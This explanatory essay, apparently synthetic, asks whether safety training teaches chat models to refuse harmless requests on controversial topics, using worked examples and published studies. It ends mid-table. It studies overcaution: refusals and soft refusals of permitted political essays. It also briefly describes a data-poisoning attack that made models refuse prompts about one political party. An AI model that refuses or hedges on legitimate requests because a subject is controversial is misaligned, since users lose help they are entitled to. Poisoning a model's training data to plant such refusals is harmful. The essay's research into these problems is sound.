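# Does Safety Training Teach Language Models to Treat Controversy as Harm?

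## What would it mean for a model to mistake controversy for harm?

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that produce text piece by piece, which developers have trained to hold a conversation and follow instructions. Developers also train them to decline certain requests, such as those for help building a bomb. This refusal training may have the side effect of making models decline harmless requests because the subject is controversial, and they might do so more often for one political side than for the other.

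Suppose one user asks a chat model to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, strengthens healthcare, and the model writes a decent essay. Another user asks it to argue that the Act weakens healthcare, and the model declines, saying it stays out of politics. The refusal is hypothetical, but both requests come from eWeek's *Anthropic*, an article on how Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, tests models for political bias.

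The refusal is a learned mistake only if it meets four conditions. It must recur, since chat models usually choose their words with some randomness and a single refusal could be chance. Something about the political dispute must cause it. It must come from training rather than from an instruction a company added before the conversation. And the developer must want the request answered, since otherwise refusing is not a mistake.

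Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says that Claude should give the best case for most viewpoints when a user asks for it, in terms that people who hold the view would recognise. The refusal is an error by that rule. But the same post lists character traits on which Anthropic has trained its models, and one of them rules out rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views" or serve as political advertising. Even a developer's own rules therefore leave some requests in doubt, because an essay against the Act could be word for word the same whether it was meant for a school debate or a campaign mailing.

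### Where refusal enters the making of a chat model

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct continuations slightly more probable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists the training data as public internet text, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated. After pretraining, a model can continue a news story or a forum argument, but it does not reliably answer questions or decline to answer them.

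Those habits come from post-training, which usually starts with example conversations written by people or other models. Each contains a good reply, and the developer trains the model to imitate these replies. Some of the conversations pair a harmful request with a polite refusal.

The next stage is training on ratings. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a rater picks the best one. The developer uses many of these picks to train a reward model to predict which answers raters will prefer. The chat model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Anthropic hires workers through outside platforms to pick answers, evaluate safety, and try to break the model's safeguards. A rater can also be another AI model that applies written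 rules.

Those rules have grown into long public documents. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Anthropic has *Claude's Constitution*. Its principal writers, Askell and Carlsmith, treat excessive caution as a real problem and write that the risks of an unhelpful model are "just as real to us" as those of a harmful or dishonest one.

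A model can learn to refuse at any of these post-training steps. Anthropic also builds reinforcement learning exercises specifically for harmlessness. It later wrote on its Alignment Science Blog that nearly all of the exercises it used for the Claude 4 models were plain chats with a user. During training, Anthropic also has a "helpful-only" version of Claude Opus 5, which shows what the same model does without safeguards.

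The developer supplies examples, scores and rules, and training strengthens whatever internal pattern leads to the approved reply. No step directly installs a definition of harm in the model. Written rules narrow the range of patterns that fit, but the model may still learn a different pattern from the one the rule-writers intended.

### Two properties that are easy to run together

Harm, for the purpose of refusal, is damage that answering a request would make more likely, such as violence, fraud, or harassment of a particular person. Controversy is public disagreement about a subject among large groups of people. A request can involve either one without the other.

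| | Controversial subject | Uncontroversial subject |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | "Write an anonymous threat for me to send to a doctor at the abortion clinic." | "Give me detailed instructions for building a bomb." |
| Harmless request | "Argue that the Affordable Care Act weakens healthcare." | "Explain how the gears on a bicycle work." |

Reversing the politics of a request does not change whether it is controversial or harmful. A threat against an anti-abortion campaigner is as harmful as one against a doctor who performs abortions, and essays for and against the Affordable Care Act are equally harmless. OpenAI draws a similar distinction in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which rules out detailed bomb-making instructions but encourages thoughtful answers to politically and culturally sensitive questions, provided that the answers don't cause significant harm or promote an agenda.

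The line between harmful and harmless is less clear than it looks in the table, because some public disputes are about harm itself. One person may see an essay against immigration as ordinary politics, while another thinks it makes life more dangerous for immigrants. No definition will settle that disagreement. A workable approach is to define over-refusal as refusing a request that is harmless under the developer's own published rules. The drawback is that the same refusal can be an over-refusal at one company and correct behaviour at another.

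Anthropic measures over-refusal in its system card as the share of benign requests that the model declines, using requests that are on sensitive subjects but appropriate to answer. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, also classify refusals caused by political sensitivity as over-refusal. They call these refusals censorship and contrast them with refusals for safety. The word "censorship" suggests outside pressure, such as a law or a government's wishes, which may sometimes be the right explanation. But a model could also learn to refuse these requests by mistake, even if everyone involved in training wanted it to answer them.

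Yadav and colleagues also separate complete refusals from partial ones, in which the model distances itself from the request but then partly answers it. Partial refusals overlap with soft refusals, a term used here for responses that look like answers but withhold the requested help by hedging, lecturing or changing the subject. For example, it is a soft refusal if a user asks for an argument against the Affordable Care Act and the model responds with three paragraphs on the importance of hearing both sides.

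### What makes a cue spurious

A cue is any feature of a request that a model can use to decide whether to refuse, such as a word, a topic or a type of task. Controversy may serve as a spurious cue.

Some invented numbers help. Say a training set holds 1,000 requests, each with the correct response attached. Of these, 200 concern controversial subjects, and 120 of the 200 are harmful. The other 800 concern uncontroversial subjects, and 80 of them are harmful. The correct response is "refuse" for every harmful request and "answer" for every harmless one. Then:

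- P(refuse | controversial) = 120/200 = 60%
- P(refuse | uncontroversial) = 80/800 = 10%

Controversy is plainly informative in this set. A crude rule that refuses everything controversial and answers everything else would get 840 of the 1,000 requests right. But now suppose the model can tell whether the content is harmful. Among harmful requests the correct response is "refuse" 100% of the time, on controversial and uncontroversial subjects alike, and among harmless requests it is "refuse" 0% of the time, again on both. In symbols:

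P(refuse | harmful content, controversy) = P(refuse | harmful content)

Controversy does not help predict the label once the harmful content is known. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) uses this condition to define a spurious feature. The paper splits each input into a core feature, which determines the label, and a spurious feature, which is correlated with the core feature but independent of the label given the core feature. In its image example, the boat is the core feature and the blue water behind it is the spurious feature.

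They also define a measure of how far a trained model relies on the spurious part. In the boat example, this means keeping the blue background, replacing the boat with a random object such as a truck, and calculating the covariance between the model's output and the original label, which shows whether the two still rise and fall together. The covariance is zero if the model ignores the background. The same test for refusals would keep the abortion clinic in the request and replace the threat with, say, a question about opening hours. If the model still tended to refuse, the subject of abortion would be contributing to its refusals.

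A spurious cue also fails to predict harm in other settings. If only 2 of every 200 controversial requests from ordinary users are harmful, a model following the crude rule refuses 198 harmless requests. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a spurious attribute as one that occurs with more than one label, so a model that predicts the label from the attribute makes errors wherever the attribute occurs with a different label.

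Nearly every word in a dataset correlates with the label to some degree, so correlation alone cannot identify the spurious cues (Eisenstein, 2022, *Informativeness and Invariance*). If restaurant reviewers who mention pizza tend to be pleased, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a good review. Editing the sentence shows the difference, because "the movie was amazing" is still positive but "the pizza was greasy" is not. But someone has to know in advance which edits should leave the label unchanged, and Eisenstein argues that this knowledge has to come from outside the data. For refusals, it comes from the developers' rules. Controversy counts as spurious because OpenAI and Anthropic have both said, in effect, that disagreement about a subject does not make a request about it harmful.

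The invented numbers also assumed that every label was correct. If raters had instead marked requests for harmless political essays as ones to refuse, controversy would predict the label even after accounting for harmful content, and a model that refused those essays would have learned the labels correctly. Users would see the same refusals in either case, but here the fault would lie in the labels rather than in how the model generalised from them.

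### Cows on the beach

Shortcut learning means learning a spurious cue in place of the property that training was meant to teach. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions. Shortcut learning differs from plain overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same kind. A model that relies on a shortcut also does well on those new examples, but fails when the examples are of a different kind.

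In a classic case, *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports that a commercial image recogniser labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal. Most photographs of cows have grass in them, so a recogniser can often identify cows by detecting grass.

Because a few holiday photos are only anecdotal evidence, Beery and colleagues also ran an experiment with camera traps, fixed cameras that photograph passing wildlife. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten sites in the American Southwest and tested it on new pictures from those sites and from nine others. It named the wrong animal in 19% of pictures from familiar sites and 41% from unfamiliar ones, although the mix of species was similar. When they cropped the pictures to the animal, the error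 rates fell to 8% and 20%. The rate at unfamiliar sites was still more than double, so the scenery around the animal can't fully explain the gap. The classifier clearly does worse at new sites, but it is less clear exactly which cue is responsible, and anyone who studies refusals has the same difficulty identifying the cue.

### Three claims that can fail separately

Put together, the suspicion about chat models consists of three claims:

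1. Controversy and harm go together in the training data.
2. The model comes to use controversy as a cue for refusal.
3. The cue is stronger for one political side, so refusals become unequal.

Controversy and harm could be correlated in the training data without affecting the finished model, if the model learned to rely on the harmful content itself as the better guide. A model could also learn to use controversy as a cue from something other than harmful examples. For instance, Anthropic has trained its models on a trait that has them present different perspectives on controversial topics, such as abortion rights, gun control and immigration policies, without giving a personal opinion. To do that, a model has to detect controversy, which is not an error in itself. It would be an error if the model generalized from withholding its opinion on these topics to refusing to help with them.

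Viewpoint asymmetry is a difference in refusal or quality of help between requests that differ only in the political side they take. Researchers measure it with paired prompts, which are two requests as alike as possible except for the side, like the two about the Affordable Care Act. The definition includes quality of help because, as Anthropic points out, a model can write three detailed paragraphs for one position and a few bullet points for the other without refusing either request.

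Now suppose that a model refuses 2% of harmless requests on quiet subjects, and that researchers test it with paired prompts on contested ones. (These figures are invented too.)

| | Refusals, side A | Refusals, side B | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 12% | 12% | Controversy raises refusals, equally for both sides |
| Model 2 | 4% | 20% | Refusals rise for both sides, much more for B |
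| Model 3 | 2% | 22% | Only side B's requests set off extra refusals |

All three models refuse 12% of contested requests on average, but they have different faults. Model 3 is the unusual one. Controversy is a property of the subject, which both requests in a pair share, so a model that responded only to controversy would refuse both sides equally often. Any gap between the sides must come from some other difference between the requests. One request might contain a slogan or phrase that the model has learned to associate with ugly arguments, which is what the claim about a stronger cue for one side means. Or one request might actually ask for something more harmful, in which case the gap could arise without a spurious cue.

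Model 1 uses controversy as a cue for refusal, but it refuses both sides equally. It would decline the essay for the Affordable Care Act exactly as often as the essay against it. Comparing the two sides would therefore show no difference, and the extra refusals would appear only in a comparison with requests on uncontroversial subjects.

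## How can refusal training teach a model the wrong cue?

In the simplest form of refusal training, a model learns to imitate refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones. Engineers call this fine-tuning because the model can already write and the extra training only adjusts how it responds.

Training lowers a number called the loss, which is large when the model finds the listed replies improbable. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write it as a weighted sum:

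L = α × Σ ℓ(harmful request, refusal) + (1 − α) × Σ ℓ(harmless request, answer)

Each ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the listed reply, given the request. It is 0 if the model is certain to produce that reply, and about 4.6 if the probability is 1%. The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0.2, each answer to a harmless request counts four times as much as each refusal. At α = 1, the answers don't count, so a model could minimize the loss by refusing every request.

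The loss formula includes the request and the reply, but not the reason for the reply. Suppose the training set contains a request for an anonymous threat against a doctor at an abortion clinic, followed by a refusal. Making the refusal more probable after that text lowers the loss by the same amount whether the model is responding to the threat, the word "abortion" or the word "anonymous". Only other examples can separate these possibilities. A harmless question about abortion, paired with an ordinary answer, would raise the loss of a model that refuses whenever it sees the word, and training would then weaken that tendency. Without such a question in the training set, the tendency doesn't raise the loss.

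Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated a simple version of this problem by training a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. Shape, position and the number of white pixels each predicted the right label, because the stars were also bigger, so nothing in the training pictures identified shape as the intended rule. The network learned position, and it did no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around.

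Refusals also tend to be alike, so they carry little information about the request. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) report that half of the replies from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct to a sample of harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information". They then fine-tuned a model to answer harmful requests with one fixed refusal and, for comparison, with one fixed sentence unrelated to refusing. The model learned both within about 100 training steps, and produced them almost perfectly for harmful requests it had never seen. To learn a stock reply, a model only needs to decide whether to use it, without representing what is wrong with the request. However, Zhang and colleagues were studying why models forget their refusals so easily, and did not test whether stock replies teach models the wrong cue.

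In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested the effect of a uniform opening. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on replies that explain why a request is dangerous, then put the same cheerful phrase, "Thank you for asking!", which is unrelated to safety, in front of every explanation. The share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model answered, on a test set called XSTest, fell from 71% to 44%. With a stock refusal in front, the share was 39%, and one such model refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. A uniform opening therefore seems to cause much of the unnecessary refusal by itself, even when its words are friendly.

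### A worked example with two political sides

An example with invented numbers shows how the political side a request takes could become a cue for refusal. A developer trains a model on 1,000 harmful requests, all refused, and 1,000 harmless ones, all answered. Of the harmful requests, 600 are controversial, with 400 taking side A of some dispute and 200 taking side B. Only 20 of the harmless requests are controversial, 10 for each side.

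| | Harmful, refused | Harmless, answered | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controversial, side A | 400 | 10 | 40 |
| Controversial, side B | 200 | 10 | 20 |
| Uncontroversial | 400 | 980 | 0.41 |

The rule "refuse if controversial" correctly refuses 600 harmful requests and answers 980 harmless ones, for an accuracy of 79% (1,580 of 2,000). Always refusing would be right 50% of the time. A model can therefore lower its loss considerably by using controversy as a cue, at least until it learns a better one.

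The likelihood ratio in the last column is the share of harmful requests that contain the cue divided by the share of harmless requests that contain it. Side A's political content is 40 times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones, and side B's is 20 times as common.

To turn the ratios into refusals, it helps to work with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of refusing against answering. If the model treats each cue as a separate piece of evidence, their contributions simply add up. Take a harmless request for an essay, and let everything in it apart from the politics contribute −3.3. With no political cue the model would refuse it 3.6% of the time. With the cue:

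- Side A: −3.3 + ln 40 = −3.3 + 3.69 = 0.39, so P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + e^−0.39) = 0.60
- Side B: −3.3 + ln 20 = −3.3 + 3.00 = −0.30, so P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + e^0.30) = 0.42

The model refuses the essay for side A 60% of the time and the equivalent essay for side B 42% of the time. Every label in the training set is correct, and nobody in the example has a political motive. The gap arises only because the set has twice as many harmful requests from side A as from side B, with the same number of harmless ones from each. Most of the increase in refusals affects both sides, though, since side B's refusal rate also rose from 3.6% to 42%.

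The size of the gap also depends on the rest of the request. If the request looked clearly innocent, so that the remaining features contributed −6 instead of −3.3, the model would refuse 9% of the time for side A and 5% for side B. A test that uses only such requests could easily miss a difference that is large for requests closer to the borderline.

Suppose the developer now replaces 580 of the ordinary harmless requests with controversial harmless ones, 390 for side A and 190 for side B. Side A then has 400 harmful and 400 harmless requests, and side B has 200 of each, so the crude rule is right only half the time. Both likelihood ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the refusal rate drops to 3.6% for both sides.

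A developer trying to be fair might add 290 harmless requests for each side. There would then be 600 harmful and 600 harmless requests overall, so controversy as a whole would not predict harm. But side A would have 400 harmful requests to 300 harmless ones, and side B would have 200 to 300. The model would refuse both sides at low rates, but it would refuse A twice as often as B, at 4.7% compared with 2.4%.

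Collecting more requests from the same place would not help either. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, explain why with a simple model of a biased collector. The collector draws from a balanced source, but whenever a feature turns up with one of the two labels, throws the example away with probability r. Among the examples that remain, the feature goes with the other label with probability

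P = 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0 this is one half, and as r approaches 1 it approaches certainty. In the example above, 400 of the 410 requests for side A are harmful, which corresponds to r = 0.975. It is as though someone had thrown away 39 of every 40 harmless requests for that side. The size of the dataset does not appear in the formula. Ten times as many requests from the same collector would leave the ratios at 40 and 20, with less statistical noise around them. (Why a collector might end up with such a lopsided set is a separate matter, and the next section takes it up.)

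A real language model may not combine evidence this neatly. The calculation applies to a model that can't yet reliably tell whether the content is harmful, because otherwise controversy would provide no further information. That could be a model early in training, a small model, or any model given a borderline request.

### How a refusal spreads to similar requests

Each training step adjusts numbers that the model uses for every request, rather than entries in a table of cues and counts. Learning to refuse one request therefore changes the model's chance of refusing others.

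Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) approximate this spillover in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*. When a model is trained to refuse a harmful request x, its chance of refusing another request x′ changes roughly in proportion to a quantity K(x′, x). K compares the two requests' gradients, which list how much each of the model's internal numbers affects its reply. If the same numbers matter for both requests, K is large, and training the model to refuse one also makes it more likely to refuse the other. To keep the calculation manageable, they consider only the first piece of text in the reply because, they argue, the rest depends heavily on it.

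Researchers fine-tuned three small open models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. As the two larger models' refusal rate for harmful requests rose above 90%, their refusal rate for harmless requests that merely sounded harmful rose above 20%. In the smallest model, the researchers tracked three requests through training: how to terminate people the user dislikes, how to eliminate jobs at a company, and what happens when a hurricane forms. Even for the hurricane question, the probability of a refusal reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training.

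K was high between harmful and harmful-sounding requests from the start, and it hardly moved during training. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the models to refuse without teaching them to tell the two kinds apart. These K values are averages over only 25 requests of each kind, and they are approximate because the full calculation won't fit in a computer's memory. The account predicts that if a model processes a harmless essay request about abortion in much the same way as a threat against an abortion doctor, learning to refuse the threat will make it more likely to refuse the essay. Lu and colleagues did not measure K for political requests. Their example of the problem is a question about how to kill a Python process, meaning a running computer program.

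An experiment that attaches refusal to a chosen word gives stronger evidence than a correlation, and Kim and Kim ran one. They made versions of a training set from the same 256 harmful requests, each targeting one of five words: drug, kill, money, steal or shoot. In each version, the roughly 51 requests containing the target word got a reply that opened with a stock refusal, while the rest got an explanation of the danger without that opening. They then tested each model on 50 harmless requests per word.

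| Word | No stock refusals | Stock refusal tied to this word | Stock refusal tied to another word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80% | 70% | 80–86% |
| Kill | 82% | 76% | 80–86% |
| Money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| Steal | 64% | 52% | 64–70% |
| Shoot | 88% | 72% | 88–90% |

The figures are the shares of harmless requests that the model answered. For all five words, the model answered least often when training had tied refusal to that word. The size of the effect is less certain. For "money", most of the 24-point drop occurred whichever word the researchers chose, so only 6 points, or three of the 50 requests, are due to the word itself. "Shoot" gives the clearest result, since eight more of its 50 harmless requests went unanswered when training targeted it, and training on the other words had no effect on it.

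Kim and Kim also checked by hand which part of a harmless request most affected the start of the reply. For the model trained with stock refusals, it was a risky-looking word in 48 of 79 XSTest requests, an uninformative word in 24, and the part that carried the meaning in only 7. For the model trained on explanations alone, it was the part that carried the meaning in 78 of the 79. So a single word can become a cue for refusal, and the form of the training replies affects how strong that cue is. However, these five words all suggest harm, and a word such as "immigration" may have a different effect.

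### Taking the harm out of a harmful request

Xue and colleagues took the harmful requests used to train a model to refuse, removed the harmful content, and tested whether the model still refused what was left.

One of their requests is for a way to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. OpenAI's GPT-4o listed the harmless events in the request, then rewrote it to keep those events and remove the crime. The rewritten request is for a legal and secure way to get documents out of a filing cabinet. To check the rewrites, the researchers sent each one back to GPT-4o and had it try again if it would not answer. They call the remaining harmless cues refusal triggers. These include events such as creating a video and stock phrases such as "Can you help me".

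The researchers had GPT-4o reword each trigger in three ways, each further from the original: a paraphrase with the same events, a version that could drop one detail, and a version that could drop several. For the filing cabinet, the most distant version is a general question about how to obtain documents safely in an office. The researchers tested a version of Llama 3 that other people had altered to stop it from refusing, so it started with almost no tendency to refuse.

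| Request | Refused before training | After, α = 1 | After, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm removed, the rest kept | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Paraphrased | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The α = 0.2 column is better evidence than the 100% figure at α = 1. At α = 1, harmless examples have no weight, so training gave the model no incentive to answer anything, and it may have refused nearly every request. At α = 0.2, training penalized failing to answer a harmless example more than failing to refuse a harmful one, yet the model still refused 71% of requests like the filing-cabinet one. It refused fewer as the wording moved away from the training examples.

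Xue and colleagues found the same pattern with Llama 2 and a variant of the training in which each refusal follows a few words of apparent agreement. At α = 0.2, the trained model refused 67% of the triggers and 32% of the most distant versions. But before this training, Llama 2 refused 22% of the triggers and only 3% of the most distant versions. The distant versions must have been more innocuous, which could explain some of the gap between 67% and 32%.

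In the table, paraphrasing the triggers barely changed the refusal rate, which went from 71.4% to 70.6%, but removing several of their events and objects changed it a lot. The model was apparently reacting more to the situation in the request than to its exact words. This matters for controversy because a political subject is more like a situation than a specific word.

The researchers then compared the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes a request. The model represents two requests similarly when their hidden states are similar. For each request in Koala, a set of everyday user requests, the researchers compared its hidden states with those of the triggers from the 15th layer upwards and averaged the similarity to the 5, 10, 15 or 20 nearest triggers. Requests that the model refused were closer to the triggers than requests it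 answered.

That fits their explanation but doesn't rule out others. Every trigger is an edited copy of a harmful request, so anything close to a trigger is probably close to the harmful original too. A model that had learned only a vague notion of danger would produce much the same result. The measurement also comes from a model trained at α = 1.

### A repair with 248 examples

If the harmless parts of harmful requests cause the mistaken refusals, training the model to answer those parts on their own should help. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of the altered Llama 3 on the same refusals but different harmless examples. One version used about 22,000 general instructions and answers from Alpaca, a public collection. The other used 248 harmless requests made from the triggers.

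| Test set | Before training | 22,000 general examples | 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless requests refused* | | | |
| Everyday requests (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Harmless counterparts of misuse requests | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| School arithmetic | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database programming | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Hard over-refusal cases | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
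| *Harmful requests not refused* | | | |
| SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

Training on the 248 matched examples worked far better than training on the 22,000 general ones on every harmless set, though the model also complied with somewhat more of the harmful requests. The matched examples had to be close to the triggers. When the researchers built them from more distant rewordings, refusals on Koala went back up from 21% to 55% and then 60%, no better than with Alpaca.

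Xue and colleagues' results contradict their claim that their method brings refusals of harmless requests below the level before training. In the table above, all five rates are higher than before training. In the same comparison on an altered version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, four of the five rates were higher and the one for arithmetic stayed at zero. With two other training methods, two of ten rates fell below the starting level, one was equal, and seven were higher. The repair removed a large part, but not all, of the over-refusal that the training had caused. On the hard cases, more than half of the harmless requests were still refused.

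The comparison with Alpaca also looks unusually harsh, because the model refused 96% of school arithmetic problems, which look nothing like harmful requests. Kim and Kim used a similar mixture without such a collapse. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 harmful requests with stock refusals, and it still solved 57% of the problems in the same arithmetic collection. Something specific to Xue and colleagues' setup probably made the general examples fail so badly, which makes the matched ones look better by comparison. Xue and colleagues also measured refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which would miss most soft refusals.

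Gardner and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for caution about editing existing examples to break a correlation. Under assumptions they consider unrealistic for language, the practical way to remove such correlations from the edited set is to have edits change the label about half the time. In one set of yes-or-no reading questions, edits changed the label a little under half the time, and most of the correlations between single words and the label disappeared. In a set of film reviews, every edit changed the label, and single words correlated with the label about as much in the edited reviews as in the originals.

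Xue and colleagues always edit a harmful request into a harmless one. This balances the words that both versions share, because "filing cabinet" appears once with a refusal and once with an answer. But words that the edit adds, such as "legally" and "securely", appear only with answers. A model could learn a new spurious cue, that a request containing "legally" should be answered. Xue and colleagues did not check for this, though it might explain some of the extra harmful requests that the model answered.

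For politics, the corresponding repair would pair a request for a threat against an abortion doctor with a request for a polite letter to the same doctor. If the result carries over, adding twenty thousand requests about unrelated topics such as recipes and holiday plans would do little to stop the model from associating abortion with harm.

### Why the easier feature can win

In the invented example, controversy predicted the label fairly well, but harmful content predicted it perfectly. Training often fails to settle on the better cue, because which feature a model relies on also depends on how easily it can extract each one from the input. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls this availability, and calls how well a feature predicts the label its predictivity. In its experiments, when two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one.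 When the difference in availability was large enough, they did so even if that feature was the worse predictor. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) also reports that image classifiers learn a shortcut more easily when it correlates more strongly with the true label.

Harm may be harder for a model to detect than a controversial topic. To recognize that a request is harmful, a model often has to work out who would do what to whom, whereas one or two words can show that the subject is abortion or gun control.

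A 2026 study of feature strength gives some support to the idea that harm is hard to pick up. The study tested 37 features of text, each with two values, against each other in pairs. In one test, Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model, was trained to separate computer code in Spanish from ordinary prose in English. The labels fit two rules equally well, one about language and one about code. When the model was then given Spanish prose and English code, where the two rules disagree, it sorted the texts by language.

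They ran 663 such pairs in both possible combinations, for 1,326 contests. The results were regular enough to give each feature a single strength score, like a chess rating. For fine-tuned models, these scores correctly predicted the winner of a left-out pair 92% of the time. The language of a text was among the strongest features, along with "leetspeak", in which digits replace letters. Harmfulness was among the weakest, along with lying, flattery and references to being an AI. In a contest between lying and emotional tone, the model confidently sorted a passage by its flat tone, although every sentence in it was false.

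Refusals followed the same ranking in a smaller test, where the model was trained to refuse one class of texts and comply with the other. When one feature was clearly stronger, the refusals followed that feature about nine times in ten.

Harmfulness competed better with other features in Qwen3.6-27B, a model about 16 times larger, though the other safety-related features gained less. Naming the intended feature in the instructions usually moved a fine-tuned model towards it. Examples in which the two features disagreed also helped, and their number mattered more than their proportion of the data. Today's leading chat models are far larger than either Qwen model, and developers also train them with written rules that name harm explicitly, which suggests that harmfulness is at less of a disadvantage in those models than in the small one.

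The authors think it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions is wrong, though they put the chance that the overall story is right at around 80%. AI tools wrote much of the code, and nobody reviewed it in detail. The authors worry most about the data, because one AI model wrote the passages and another checked the labels. The contests are also more extreme than real training, because the two features agreed in every training example. "Harmfulness" here meant passages of bad advice, while a chat model deciding whether to refuse has to judge a request.

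### Would controversy behave like these cues?

Controversy was not among the 37 features. The closest features were whether a text argues for a position, whether its wording is emotional, and whether its subject is medical. Xue and colleagues did not separate controversial requests from others either. Applying their results to politics is therefore an inference, and some parts of it are better supported than others.

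The best-supported claim is that a model can learn to refuse a political subject. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes an attack in which altered training data made several Llama and Falcon models refuse to respond to prompts about the Democratic Party. The attacker chose the data to produce those refusals.

Released models can also learn accidental correlations. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched 10,000 examples from the training data of the chat model Tülu 3 and found that many answers to maths problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The phrase came from a formatting instruction given to the model that generated the data. Tülu 3 learned the phrase and used it most when a problem had several parts and featured a character. It did the same with coding problems that had those features. Apparently nobody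 intended the characters to be a cue. This phrase is harmless, but the same kind of learning could teach a model to refuse questions about a particular subject.

It is much less certain that a correlation in the data would produce a strong habit. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted irrelevant patterns, such as a date in correct answers, in the training data of Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They planted each pattern in either 10% or 90% of the examples, and compared imitation with two methods that learn from pairs of better and worse answers. Across 162 trained models, accuracy was often lower when 90% of the examples contained the pattern, but in several setups it barely changed, and in a few it improved. Imitation held up better on questions about a document, while the other two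 methods did better in arithmetic.

Controversy could do no damage, as the date did none in some setups, particularly in a large model that recognizes harmful content well. The refusal rates of 60% and 42% in the worked example came from an extreme imbalance of 600 harmful political requests to 20 harmless ones. If there were 300 harmless requests, split between the two sides in the same proportions as the harmful ones, the likelihood ratio would be 2 for both sides and the model would refuse about 7% of the harmless essays. A developer's training set could resemble either case, depending on where its harmful requests came from and how many harmless political requests it included.

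## Where would training data link controversy to harm?

Training could link controversy to harm at four points: when developers collect harmful requests, when raters judge answers, when developers train a reward model on the ratings, and when developers write rules. The companies behind the best-known chat models publish little of their refusal data, so most of the evidence comes from public datasets and open models.

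### Politics as a category of harm

Some public datasets list politics as a kind of harm. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) sorts unsafe answers into 14 categories, including "Controversial Topics, Politics" alongside terrorism and child abuse. The category covers sensitive issues "that could lead to disagreement or conflict", which is almost exactly what controversy means and doesn't require that anyone get hurt.

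To build the dataset, Ji and colleagues took provocative questions from earlier collections, including one that Anthropic had released, and had a small open model, Alpaca-7B, answer them. A team of more than 70 raters then marked each question-answer pair as safe or unsafe. The researchers told the raters that a safe answer on a political subject stays neutral and presents both sides, while a strong subjective opinion is unsafe. Their example of an unsafe answer was the claim that most Trump supporters have a low level of education. They made exceptions for settled moral questions, such as whether Hitler was a bad person. They also listed encouraging users to join demonstrations under the same heading as arson and street shootings.

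Under these rules, an essay arguing that the Affordable Care Act weakens healthcare would probably count as unsafe even if the user had asked for it, and so would an essay arguing the opposite. If a model refused to write either, the labels would be at fault. But the rules apply to the answer, not the request, so a balanced answer to the same request counts as safe. Ji and colleagues also told raters to rank an informative safe answer above a flat refusal. Training on these ratings might therefore produce more soft refusals, such as a survey of both sides instead of the requested essay, than outright ones.

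Several later datasets have similar categories. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024), a test for models that read both images and text, uses the same category name and defines it by strong disagreement. *Falcon* (2025) has "Politics" among its 13 harm categories. *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation* (2024) includes a group of "controversial" harm types, one of which covers human rights and freedom of expression. One example question in the group is whether Gamal Abdel Nasser, a former president of Egypt, was a dictator.

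Other researchers define harm differently. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) has seven hazard categories, including hate and violent crimes, but none for politics. *ShieldLM* (2024), which describes a model for detecting unsafe answers, lists disputed policies and public figures as "controversial scenarios", along with moral dilemmas and borderline content. Most of these datasets are meant for testing models, so they are better evidence of how researchers think about harm than of what any chat model learned from.

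### Counting the harmless political requests

How well controversy predicts harm also depends on the harmless examples. *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the number of ratings in each BeaverTails category. Some of them, with the training and test portions added together, are:

| Label | Ratings |
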